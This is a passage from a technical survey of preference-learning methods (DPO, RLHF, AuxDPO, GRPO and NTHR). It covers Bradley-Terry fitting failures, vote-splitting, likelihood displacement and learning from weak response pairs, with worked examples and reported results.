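If the reward is accurate, RLHF cannot finish with a lower average reward than the reference model. As in the coverage argument, the average reward of RLHF's solution minus the KL penalty must be at least the reference model's average reward. The penalty is never negative, so the solution's average reward must also be at least that high. This holds for any model, however few parameters it has.

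In the example, RLHF also moves in the right direction. Near θ = 0, a small change in θ moves probability between the first and second responses and leaves the third at about one third. With rewards r₁ and r₂ for the first two responses, the RLHF objective is approximately

1 + θ(r₁ − r₂)/3 − βθ²/3

This is highest at θ = (r₁ − r₂)/(2β), or −0.5/β. The third response's reward doesn't affect this choice, because the model can barely change that response's probability. The comparison counts don't affect it either. But DPO has to use the same θ to fit the comparisons with the third response, which moves θ in the wrong direction.

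The guarantee holds only if the reward model has learned the rewards correctly. In this example, a separate network can learn the rewards 1, 2 and 0 because the language model's single parameter doesn't restrict it. Fitting a reward model with its own limits could involve similar compromises.

### Adding variables to repair the fit

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data and trains the offsets together with the model's parameters. If the offsets were unconstrained, they could fit all the labels by themselves and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that could be added to the true rewards without changing the RLHF solution, assuming the model stays close to the reference.

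In the example, this means that the first and second responses must have the same offset, since adding equal amounts to r₁ and r₂ doesn't change r₁ − r₂. Let d be that offset minus the third response's. The model's three differences in reward become

- βθ + d for the first minus the third
- 2βθ for the first minus the second
- −βθ + d for the second minus the third.

Setting βθ = −0.5 and d = 1.5 gives the true differences, 1, −1 and 2. Every term in the loss is then at its minimum, so the counts no longer affect the result. In the simulations, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 with both sets of counts, and the average reward rose to 1.20.

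AuxDPO only makes the best response the most likely, although the paper describes this as keeping the correct order. The first response has a higher reward than the third, but its probability is only 0.19, compared with 0.31 for the third. No method could avoid this without adding a parameter to the model.

The method also helped real language models. Gopalan and colleagues tested it on RewardBench 2, which has about 1,870 prompts with better and worse responses. They trained the models either on 80% of the benchmark, keeping the rest for testing, or on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage change in ranking accuracy relative to the model before training.

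| Model | DPO, same benchmark | AuxDPO, same benchmark | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +56.0% | +66.7% | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +77.2% | +86.4% | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +55.1% | +65.3% | −8.2% | +18.4% |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in all six comparisons on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that the researchers turned into pairs of right and wrong answers.

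The improvement extended to the answers that Llama 3.1 8B generated. Before preference training, it answered 25.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In some subjects DPO made the model worse. For example, its accuracy on law questions fell from 27.3% to 23.6% with DPO but rose to 34.5% with AuxDPO.

The extra variables require more memory. In the 8-billion-parameter runs, most of the graphics processors reserved about 81 gigabytes each for AuxDPO, compared with 26 for DPO.

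### How much this matters for large models

The general theory assumes that β is large, so that the trained model stays near the reference. Developers often use 0.1 or even 0.01.

The reversal in the three-response example doesn't depend on this assumption, because the differences in implicit reward there are exact multiples of βθ at any β. A smaller β makes the reversal more severe. With the same unbalanced counts and β = 0.1, DPO ends at θ = 4, where the best response has a probability of 0.03%. The average reward is 0.98, close to its starting value, because the model almost always writes the first response.

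AuxDPO's guarantee depends on the assumption. At β = 1, the RLHF objective is highest near θ = −1.0, where the average reward is 1.42. AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only half as far.

A more serious objection is that large models may have enough capacity to fit their preference data. The example has one parameter for three responses. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and the UltraFeedback data contain about 340,000 pairs of responses, which gives roughly 12,000 parameters for each response. If the gradients of the responses' log probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, small changes to the parameters can give these responses any combination of implicit rewards. The model then doesn't have to compromise between training pairs.

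In that case, AuxDPO would also become ordinary DPO, because only zero offsets satisfy its constraint exactly. But for large models, the researchers enforce the constraint only approximately, one batch at a time, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Some of AuxDPO's gains may therefore come from another effect, such as giving each pair its own adjustable target.

Having enough parameters to fit the training pairs doesn't guarantee a good fit for other responses. The same parameters determine the probabilities of all text outside the data, and there are far too few of them to fit every possible reward there. Some developers also update only a small part of the network to save memory, which makes compromises more likely.

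Gopalan and colleagues varied how many parameters they trained in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. AuxDPO did much better than DPO when they trained only the network's last block or a small add-on to the network, as expected if limited capacity hurts DPO. But AuxDPO also helped when they trained every parameter, where limited capacity is a weaker explanation.

### Preferences that no score can express

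Gopalan and colleagues assume that the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that only the language model has limits. Wills and colleagues instead allow the language model to be arbitrarily large and study preferences that no set of rewards can fit.

The log-odds of a preference are f(A, B) = log [P / (1 − P)], where P is the share of raters who prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, f(A, B) equals A's reward minus B's. Going around any three responses, each reward therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

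f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

This rule fails when preferences are cyclic. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, each term is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the sum is 2.54. Such cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

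Preferences with a clear order can break the rule too. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. Then f(A, B) and f(B, C) are each 0.41 and f(C, A) is −0.41, so the sum is 0.41. For the sum to be zero, 69% would have to prefer A to C.

The next table shows the scores' best fit to three sets of preferences, assuming raters compare every pair equally often. The predictions are the shares that the best-fitting scores imply.

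| Preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Predicted, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Equal majorities | 60% | 60% | 60% | 57%, 57%, 63% |
| One large majority | 55% | 95% | 55% | 39%, 79%, 71% |

In the cycle example, all three scores are equal, so perfect DPO training leaves the model unchanged. In the example with equal majorities, the predictions are slightly wrong but still rank the responses correctly.

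In the last case, the preferences contain no cycle. Most raters prefer A to both other responses, but the best-fitting scores put B ahead of A because B wins more comparisons overall. B beats C by so much that it wins 140 of every 200 comparisons, while A wins only 110. More data or a larger network would not correct this, and an ordinary reward model that relies on Bradley-Terry would make the same error.

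Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl to measure how far preferences depart from the rule. It is the square of the three-way sum, averaged over randomly drawn responses. They proved that it is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

They also proved bounds on the excess loss, which is the best loss that a score can reach minus the best that any predictor could reach. If the scores can take any form, the excess is at most

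triangle-curl / 24

If the network has limited capacity, the upper bound has a second term that measures how poorly the network approximates the best scores. For the standard neural networks in the analysis, this term approaches zero as the network grows. The triangle-curl term stays the same because it depends only on the preferences.

The excess loss also has a lower bound of δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, provided all the true and predicted shares lie strictly between δ and 1 − δ. Under that condition, if the triangle-curl is positive, no increase in network size can eliminate the excess loss.

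For the cycle, with three equally likely responses, the triangle-curl is 1.44. The excess loss is 0.055, within the bounds of about 0.022 and 0.060. For the equal majorities, the triangle-curl is only 0.037 and the excess loss is about 0.0015, so breaking the rule adds little loss. The last set has a triangle-curl of 1.93, higher than the cycle's, so a clear order among responses doesn't guarantee a good fit.

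Limited data also introduces estimation error, which can increase as the network grows. So a larger network is not always better, even though it can represent more scores.

These results don't show how large the problem is in practice. The theory excludes unanimous preferences because their log-odds are infinite. Most data sets also record only one label per pair, and Wills and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a method for estimating the triangle-curl from data.

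### Near-duplicate responses

Another failure appears when raters choose from a list with several responses of the same kind. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to lists gives each response a chance of winning proportional to e raised to its reward. Adding a third option therefore doesn't change the ratio between the chances of the first two, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

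*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat", the two responses have equal rewards. Adding the synonym "feline" with the same reward gives each word a predicted share of one third. But half of people would still choose "dog", and the cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

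Vote-splitting of this kind can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and a list contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The first two answers get 30% of the votes each, and the third gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares gives the minority's answer a reward 0.29 higher than the other two. If raters had compared just one answer of each kind, the model would have given the majority's answer a reward 0.41 higher.

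Xu, Dong and colleagues proved that both RLHF and DPO can fail in this way with lists of three or more responses. In their simplified setting, the order reverses when the kind of response most raters prefer makes up, on average, a larger share of mixed lists (those containing both kinds) than the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer one kind and the reference model writes it 80% of the time, that kind makes up an average of 66% of mixed lists of four, so the order reverses. A reference model that often writes what most people want can therefore make the reversal more likely. With pairs, the order does not reverse, because each kind always makes up half of a mixed pair.

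They also tested a real reward model, built on a small version of PaLM 2, on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. The answers came from GPT-3.5, which was usually brief, and GPT-4, which usually gave more detail. GPT-4 also rated the answers, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70%. It chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it was comparing two answers or four.

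When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly on new pairs. When each example contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy on the same test fell below 50% because it tended to favour GPT-3.5. The three GPT-4 answers had split 70% of the votes, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%. The experiment used one question and simulated raters, but the researchers report similar results with other questions.

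Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that converting choices from lists into pairs might be more robust, though they warn it may have other flaws. Pairing the winner with every loser doesn't solve the problem. In the example with three answers, the minority's answer wins 40% of the time and beats two majority answers when it does, while each majority answer wins 30% of the time and beats one minority answer. The minority's kind therefore wins 57% of the comparisons between kinds. Asking raters to rank the whole list would restore the majority's correct share of 60%, since everyone in the majority would place both of their preferred answers above the third.

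Standard DPO data contain pairs, so vote-splitting doesn't affect them directly. But some other losses fail even with pairs because they treat a response's log probability as its reward. Xu, Dong and colleagues analysed two of them, inclusive learning and SLiC. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that can be written in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that can be written in 100 ways. To match that split, inclusive learning trains the model to make each majority wording 1.5 times as likely as each minority wording. Because the minority's answer has ten times as many wordings, the model gives the majority's answer only 13% of the time. The researchers expect this to favour long answers, which people can usually phrase in more ways.

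DPO avoids this problem because it compares each response with its probability under the reference model. If the reference gives the majority's answer 80% of the time, perfect DPO training at β = 1 multiplies the ratio of majority to minority answers by 1.5, from 4 to 6. The model then gives the majority's answer 86% of the time, however many wordings each answer has.

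## When a falling likelihood does no harm

DPO has made many chat models better at following instructions, even though preferred responses often lose probability during training. Razin and colleagues infer that likelihood displacement may often be benign in this setting. The inference is indirect, because a model could improve overall even if displacement harms it.

### Why developers should expect some fall

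In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues expected preferred responses to lose probability after SFT, because any change to the model lowers the average log probability of the reference model's own responses by KL(p_ref ‖ p).

A negative average log ratio does not by itself force the preferred response's probability down. Suppose training moves that probability from 0.45 to 0.89, moves the dispreferred response's from 0.45 to 0.01, and leaves everything else at 0.10. The log ratios of the two responses are +0.68 and −3.81. The average over all responses, weighted by their probabilities before training, is −1.41, even though the preferred response has become more likely.

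If SFT on the preferred responses succeeds completely, the reference model generates each response with the same probability as the source of the preferred responses. DPO can then only lower the average log probability of the preferred responses or leave it unchanged.

In practice, SFT doesn't succeed completely, and a model can still memorise particular responses. In the refusal experiment, the preferred responses were the model's own, yet adding an SFT term to the loss raised their log probability by 20 or more. The argument therefore implies that a fall is likely, but not that it is inevitable. It also cannot explain the falls that Razin and colleagues found in models without SFT.

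The argument also doesn't separate harmless displacement from catastrophic displacement. Suppose the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, and "yes" and "No" 0.005 each. Training cuts "Yes" to 0.03 and moves the lost 0.96 to one of the other two. The KL divergence is 3.4 in either case, so the expected fall in log-likelihood is the same whether training changes the capitalisation or reverses the answer. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warned that DPO would lower the probability of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

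### How far the likelihood can fall before quality drops

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured likelihood and quality in the same runs. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. As held-out preferred summaries lost probability, the models' win rate first rose and then fell.

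They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. Calling them necessary is a weak claim. By the argument above, if the preferred responses have lost no likelihood on average, the model has hardly moved from the reference and has had little chance to improve. The later decline is more informative. When β allowed large changes, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of the data and then declined.

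In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that assign a higher likelihood to preferred responses also produce better output. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a private data set of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings. The hinge loss stops widening the gap between the preferred and undesired responses once it is large enough. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models.

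The best answers usually came from models in the middle of the range of preferred likelihoods. Neither making the preferred responses as likely as possible nor combining a high preferred likelihood with a low dispreferred one gave the best results. For both model sizes, a curve with one bend fitted the results with errors about a quarter smaller than a straight line's. Answer length did not correlate significantly with likelihood, so longer answers probably don't explain the pattern.

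Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a moderate fall in likelihood to diversity. Models with lower likelihoods for preferred responses used more varied phrases across their answers. But models with higher likelihoods did better on two sets of factual questions. The likelihoods were measured on UltraFeedback responses, not on the factual answers, so this may only mean that models that changed less also lost less knowledge. Still, the result fits the idea that a fall in likelihood does more harm when a question has one right answer.

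They also looked for signs that the fall in likelihood had gone too far. For each next token, they calculated the entropy over the ten most likely candidates, which is highest when all ten are equally likely. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy rose at first and later fell, and it often began to fall when quality peaked.

If there are only two candidate tokens, and the preferred one has a probability of 0.8 and the alternative 0.2, the entropy is 0.72 bits. As probability shifts to the alternative, the entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equal, then falls back to 0.72 when the alternative reaches 0.8. Falling entropy can therefore mean that other tokens have overtaken the preferred ones, as in the squeezing effect.

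The hinge loss failed in a different way. Entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so the models drew more tokens from outside the top ten. This makes the text more random and can lead a model to mix languages. A developer using these measures to decide when to stop training would have to watch both entropy and the top-ten probability.

### Learning from two weak responses

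Sometimes a developer should want both responses to become less likely. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes training a model on pairs in which neither response is better than what the model can already write. Copying the preferred response would make the model worse, but the model can still learn what counts as better from the difference between the two.

A deliberately artificial experiment tested this using the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer.

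| Training | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Answers like either one in the training pairs must have become very rare. This is a large improvement by the experiment's own measure, but no reader would want the result. The pairs correctly ranked more headings above fewer, but they set no upper limit.

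The method also worked on ordinary tasks. Tülu 3 8B averaged 57.2 on eleven tests after SFT. DPO on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B's response was preferred to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised this to 63.4, although the 3B model averaged only 57.5. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, gave 63.0. In another experiment, SFT on preferred responses from weak models lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

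The paper proves a version of this for a simple classifier with two possible labels. A student learns to prefer a weak teacher's labels to an even weaker teacher's. Where the teachers agree, their effects on the student cancel, so the student learns only from the examples where they disagree, and on those the better teacher is right more often.

In this setting each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle to the correct direction. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 for the student, 0.3 for the better teacher and 0.1 for the weaker one, giving accuracies of about 80%, 60% and 53%. The useful part of the update is proportional to (0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.072. The teachers' mistakes could also reinforce the student's own, but unrelated mistakes are almost perpendicular in 10,000 dimensions, so this effect is typically only about 0.007. Training for too long would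 still teach the student its teachers' mistakes.

*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found a similar benefit in reasoning. Training on pairs in which a 7-billion-parameter model's response was preferred to a 3-billion-parameter model's improved the student about as much as training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

But a gap between the responses is not always enough to improve a model. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on preference pairs from two sizes of ZeroSearch, a family of search models, lowered its score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points.

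The more telling failure came from training on strong responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Tülu got worse only when the preferred responses came from the 72B model and the dispreferred ones from the 32B or 14B model. Preferred and dispreferred responses both became less likely during this training. The paper suggests that this is especially harmful when both are much better than what the model being trained writes, because it learns to avoid good answers. The quality gap between such large models is probably also small, so the fall in likelihood may not be the only cause.

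### What the downward push contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied the role of pushing down dispreferred responses in DPO by separating its effect from that of pushing up preferred ones. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and recorded the final models' answers to new prompts. They then calculated whether each push, at earlier points in training, moved the model towards those answers.

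For UltraFeedback prompts, tested on Pythia, the upward push on preferred responses did most of the work. For prompts from the HH data, the roles changed during training in both models. The upward push moved them towards their final answers early on while the downward push worked against it, and later the two swapped roles. So the probability that the downward push frees can help to form a model's answers to less familiar prompts. (These are only the answers the model ended up giving, which need not be good ones.)

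Next, Wang and colleagues removed each push during the period when it worked against the final answers. Removing the downward push early in training lowered both models' win rates on AlpacaEval, as did removing the upward push later. They conclude that each push usefully restrains the other. The early result is more informative because it compares DPO with something close to SFT on the preferred responses. The later test leaves the model learning only what to avoid, which is a known cause of instability.

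Their own improved schedule complicates this conclusion. For Pythia, it uses only the upward push, at double strength, for the first 2,500 steps, then gradually shifts to the downward push. It beat ordinary DPO on all three models they tested, so leaving out the downward push early may lower quality at that stage without harming the final model.

### Which responses gain

Keeping the preferred responses likely does not guarantee good behaviour either. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised DPO loss and an SFT term. Over eight runs, the preferred responses ended close to their original probability. But the model's accuracy at sorting questions about company filings into five categories fell by 30 points, while its accuracy at extracting three details from a filing fell by only about half a point. The preference data contained neither task,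 so the likelihood of the preferred responses did not predict this difference.

The extraction task also produced a clear case of harmless displacement. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% when Yuan accepted equivalent forms, such as "1" for "Item 1". The model had mostly switched from one correct form to another, which matters only to software that needs the exact text.

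Open-ended writing offers many such alternatives. A particular poem might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ before training, so reducing that to zero would not noticeably change how often the model writes good poems. The fall matters only as a sign of what is happening to other good answers. Paraphrases also lost probability in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, but other good answers need not be paraphrases, since two good poems on the same subject can have almost nothing in common.

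A refusal can also be worded in many ways, but refusals tend to resemble one another, and nearly every other coherent answer to an unsafe request helps with it. Training that lowers the probability of one refusal can therefore lower the probability of many others, and most of the probability that refusals lose as a group goes to answers that help. When the answer is a one-word "Yes" or "No", there are even fewer good alternatives. Mathematics is closer to this case than to poetry because few solutions are correct.

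Even for refusals, the likelihood of the preferred response can be a misleading measure. Training on the pairs with the lowest CHES scores raised the refusal rate even though that likelihood fell. A developer can instead sample answers and count the refusals.

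## Whether reward models and reinforcement learning avoid the problem

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers during training and a reward model scores them. Training can therefore lower the probability of bad responses that appear in no preference pair, which DPO on fixed pairs cannot do directly. But preference comparisons contain little information about responses unlike those compared, whether they are used to train a reward model or in DPO. Lowering the probability of wrong answers can also still make correct ones less likely.

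### What sampling changes

In the first worked example, DPO left 77% of the probability on responses outside the pair. A model in that state under RLHF would write such responses about 77 times in 100, and each would receive a score. Suppose every whole response has its own adjustable number, which a softmax turns into a probability. One small step on the RLHF objective then changes the number for response y in proportion to

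p(y | x) · [a(y) − average of a], where a(y) = r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Training lowers the probability of a response whose a(y) is below the model's average. If the reward model slightly overrates a response, the KL term in a(y) soon stops that response's probability from rising.

The factor p(y | x) makes this correction weak for rare responses. A harmful answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight samples, so training may have little effect on it until it becomes common. Sampling also does not repair the ranking of fixed pairs. Chen and colleagues found that RLHF models ranked such pairs about as inaccurately as DPO models.

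### What comparisons still leave open

Developers fit the reward model to differences between scores, as DPO fits its margin. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.45 to the preferred response, 0.45 to the dispreferred one and 0.10 to a third response, and β is 1. Both reward models below score the preferred response four points above the dispreferred one, so both have a loss of 0.018 on the pair. The last column gives the exact RLHF solution.

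| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third response | Probabilities after RLHF, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Reward model B | −2 | −6 | 0 | 0.38, 0.01, 0.62 |

With reward model B, the preferred response loses probability even though the label is correct, the reward model fits it, and the KL penalty applies in full. This happens because the comparisons never include the third response.

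Drawing more samples does not expose the reward model's error, because the same model scores them, but collecting new labels on those samples would. Reward models may still misjudge unfamiliar responses less often than DPO, as they did in some of Razin, Lin and colleagues' tests. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues doubt that either kind of model generalises well far from its training data, given how often reinforcement learning over-optimises a reward model.

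### When each method wins

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by the true reward of the final model minus its KL penalty. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in which case the result depends on what each network can express.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
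|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the best policy | Both reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| Language model cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

A weak reward model hurts RLHF because the language model is trained on the reward model's scores, which have lost some of the information in the original labels. DPO suffers when the language model itself is weak, because of the compromises between comparisons that Gopalan and colleagues described. Fresh samples don't necessarily solve DPO's problem. Shi, Song and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO still performs worse than RLHF, even with a sampler designed to bring the two objectives together.

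If the reward model and the policy are both too weak but can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and DPO on fresh samples can sometimes outperform both.

The language model probably has a harder task in practice than the reward model, which scores a finished response. The language model has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so the best probability for that token depends on the reward of each possible completion and how likely the reference model is to write it. A simple reward can therefore require complicated token probabilities.

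This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi, Song and colleagues analysed a task with two-token responses and d measurable features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the squared error of a reward model can shrink in proportion to k log(d) / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d / n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the first expression is about a hundred times smaller than the second.

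Real rewards may be less sparse than that. The paper cites a finding that an effective reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, k log(d) would then be between 35% and 62% of d, a modest advantage before counting the constants that such bounds leave out. The faster rate also requires a strict limit on how many features the reward model uses, and a model fitted under that limit is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a proven rate that is too slow to establish an advantage at the sample sizes where the bound on DPO applies.

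Small experiments matched the predictions. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on a safety data set, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF performed better when they froze half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. DPO on fresh samples performed better when they trained the whole language model but restricted the reward model to its last block and output layer. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did, especially when data were scarce.

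### Why a detour through a reward model can help

Swamy and colleagues started from a puzzle. A reward model trained on a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons do, and sampling adds none. They proved that if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards, and optimisation is perfect, RLHF and direct training on the pairs give the same result. (With a reference model, the proof also requires that the language model can express the solution.)

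Their experiments on Reddit summaries gave a different result. They trained Pythia models with ordinary DPO, and trained reward models from the same starting checkpoint on the same comparisons. For the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. The loss and all the training settings stayed the same. Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of data set sizes.

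Further tests gave evidence against several explanations for the difference. The KL penalty cannot explain it, because both versions used the same penalty. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely raised its win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training finds a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only the language models that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all language models. If so, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It nearly did for two-word summaries, where online DPO gained about one point. It vanished entirely when the researchers rewarded word overlap with a human-written summary, because judging that overlap requires knowing the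 human-written summary.

The two-word result may also be due to the shortness of the responses, which share almost no text through which lowering the probability of one could lower that of the other. The study reports win rates, not the probabilities of preferred responses, so it cannot show how much of the usual gap comes from displacement.

### DPO on fresh samples

One of the same experiments helps separate the benefit of using the model's own responses from the benefit of sampling repeatedly. The original pairs already came from the model after SFT, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO starting from that model only matched ordinary DPO, but a round starting from the DPO-trained model, using that model's new responses, improved it further.

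The refusal experiment shows why repeated sampling matters. Razin and colleagues sampled training pairs from their models only once, before training. If they had sampled again partway through, the harmful answers that were gaining probability would have begun to appear in the pairs. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, half of all new pairs would contain one refusal and one non-refusal, and DPO would make the non-refusal less likely. The safe answers that Xu and colleagues obtained from repeated rounds of sampling and labelling are consistent with this explanation.

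The benefit comes from the labels. Swamy and colleagues examined SPIN, a method that treats SFT examples as preferred and the model's own fresh samples as dispreferred, without checking whether those samples are worse. With a linear loss, its average update is identical to that of SFT, because the updates that lower the probability of the model's own samples average to zero.

With suitable sampling, the gradient of online DPO also approximates that of the RLHF objective. Shi, Song and colleagues proved that the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows or as the implicit reward fits the true one less well. In their GPT-2 experiments, RLHF clearly outperformed online DPO once they increased the reward scale from 0.4 to 4.

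### Correct answers that lose probability under GRPO

Developers widely use GRPO to train models on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can check the answer. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, often eight, and each receives a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm compares the responses by computing each one's advantage, (r − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in the others, with a limit on how far one update can go. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out,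 the model learns from a group only if it contains both right and wrong answers.

This makes GRPO resemble DPO with several responses on each side. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues extended Razin and colleagues' third theorem to such groups. They added the assumption that each update uses fresh samples, so that the limit on its size has no effect. If q is the share of correct responses, the rate at which a correct response gains log probability includes the term

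√((1 − q) / q) · S₊ − √(q / (1 − q)) · S₋

S₋ is a sum over every pairing of a token in a given correct response with a token in the wrong responses. Each pair adds α · (h · h′), where h and h′ are the hidden embeddings at the two positions and α is the inner product of the two prediction errors. S₊ is the same sum with the correct responses in place of the wrong ones. When S₋ is large, the likelihood of the given response rises less or falls.

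The contribution is largest when both responses use the same token in similar contexts and the model gave it a low probability both times. α is about 0.64 if the token had a probability of 0.2 in each place, but only about 0.0025 if the probability was 0.95.

In one of their examples, the task is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly, then compares them with a list of odd numbers that stops at 27, so it misses 29 and gives 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises the correct list of primes as heavily as the wrong final answer.

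To measure the effect, Deng, Ren and colleagues used questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They applied a single GRPO update for one question, recorded how much the log probability of its correct responses changed, and reset the model before the next question. They tested a general 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for mathematics and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With the DeepSeek model, correct responses became less likely on a substantial share of questions. With the two Qwen models, correct responses to many questions gained very little probability. Removing the part of the update that lowers the probability of incorrect responses often made the gains several times larger.

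But removing the penalties altogether made the mathematics model worse, with an average of 39.8% on five mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for ordinary GRPO. The remedy, NTHR, therefore weakens only some of the penalties. For each token of a wrong response, it sums α · (h · h′) over all the tokens of the correct responses. If the total exceeds a threshold based on how strongly the correct responses support one another, NTHR multiplies the token's penalty by 2 · |0.5 − q|, where q is the fraction of responses that are correct. This halves the penalty when a quarter of the responses are correct and removes it when half are.

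| Model and training data | Before | GRPO | NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, MATH | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, MATH | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B, DeepScaler | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

NTHR has the higher average in every case, but two very small tests count as much as the larger ones in those averages. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the whole gain comes from about five more correct answers on AMC and one more on AIME, while its combined score on the three larger tests fell. The likelihood measurements are better evidence for the mechanism, because sparing the selected tokens raised the probability of correct responses far more than sparing the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

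### When cancellation is useful

A small gain for a correct response is not always a fault. In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that opposing updates to the tokens that responses share help GRPO assign credit to the parts of a response that matter. They found that nearly half of all token probabilities moved against the sign of their response's advantage, and that this mostly stopped when they trained on correct responses alone.

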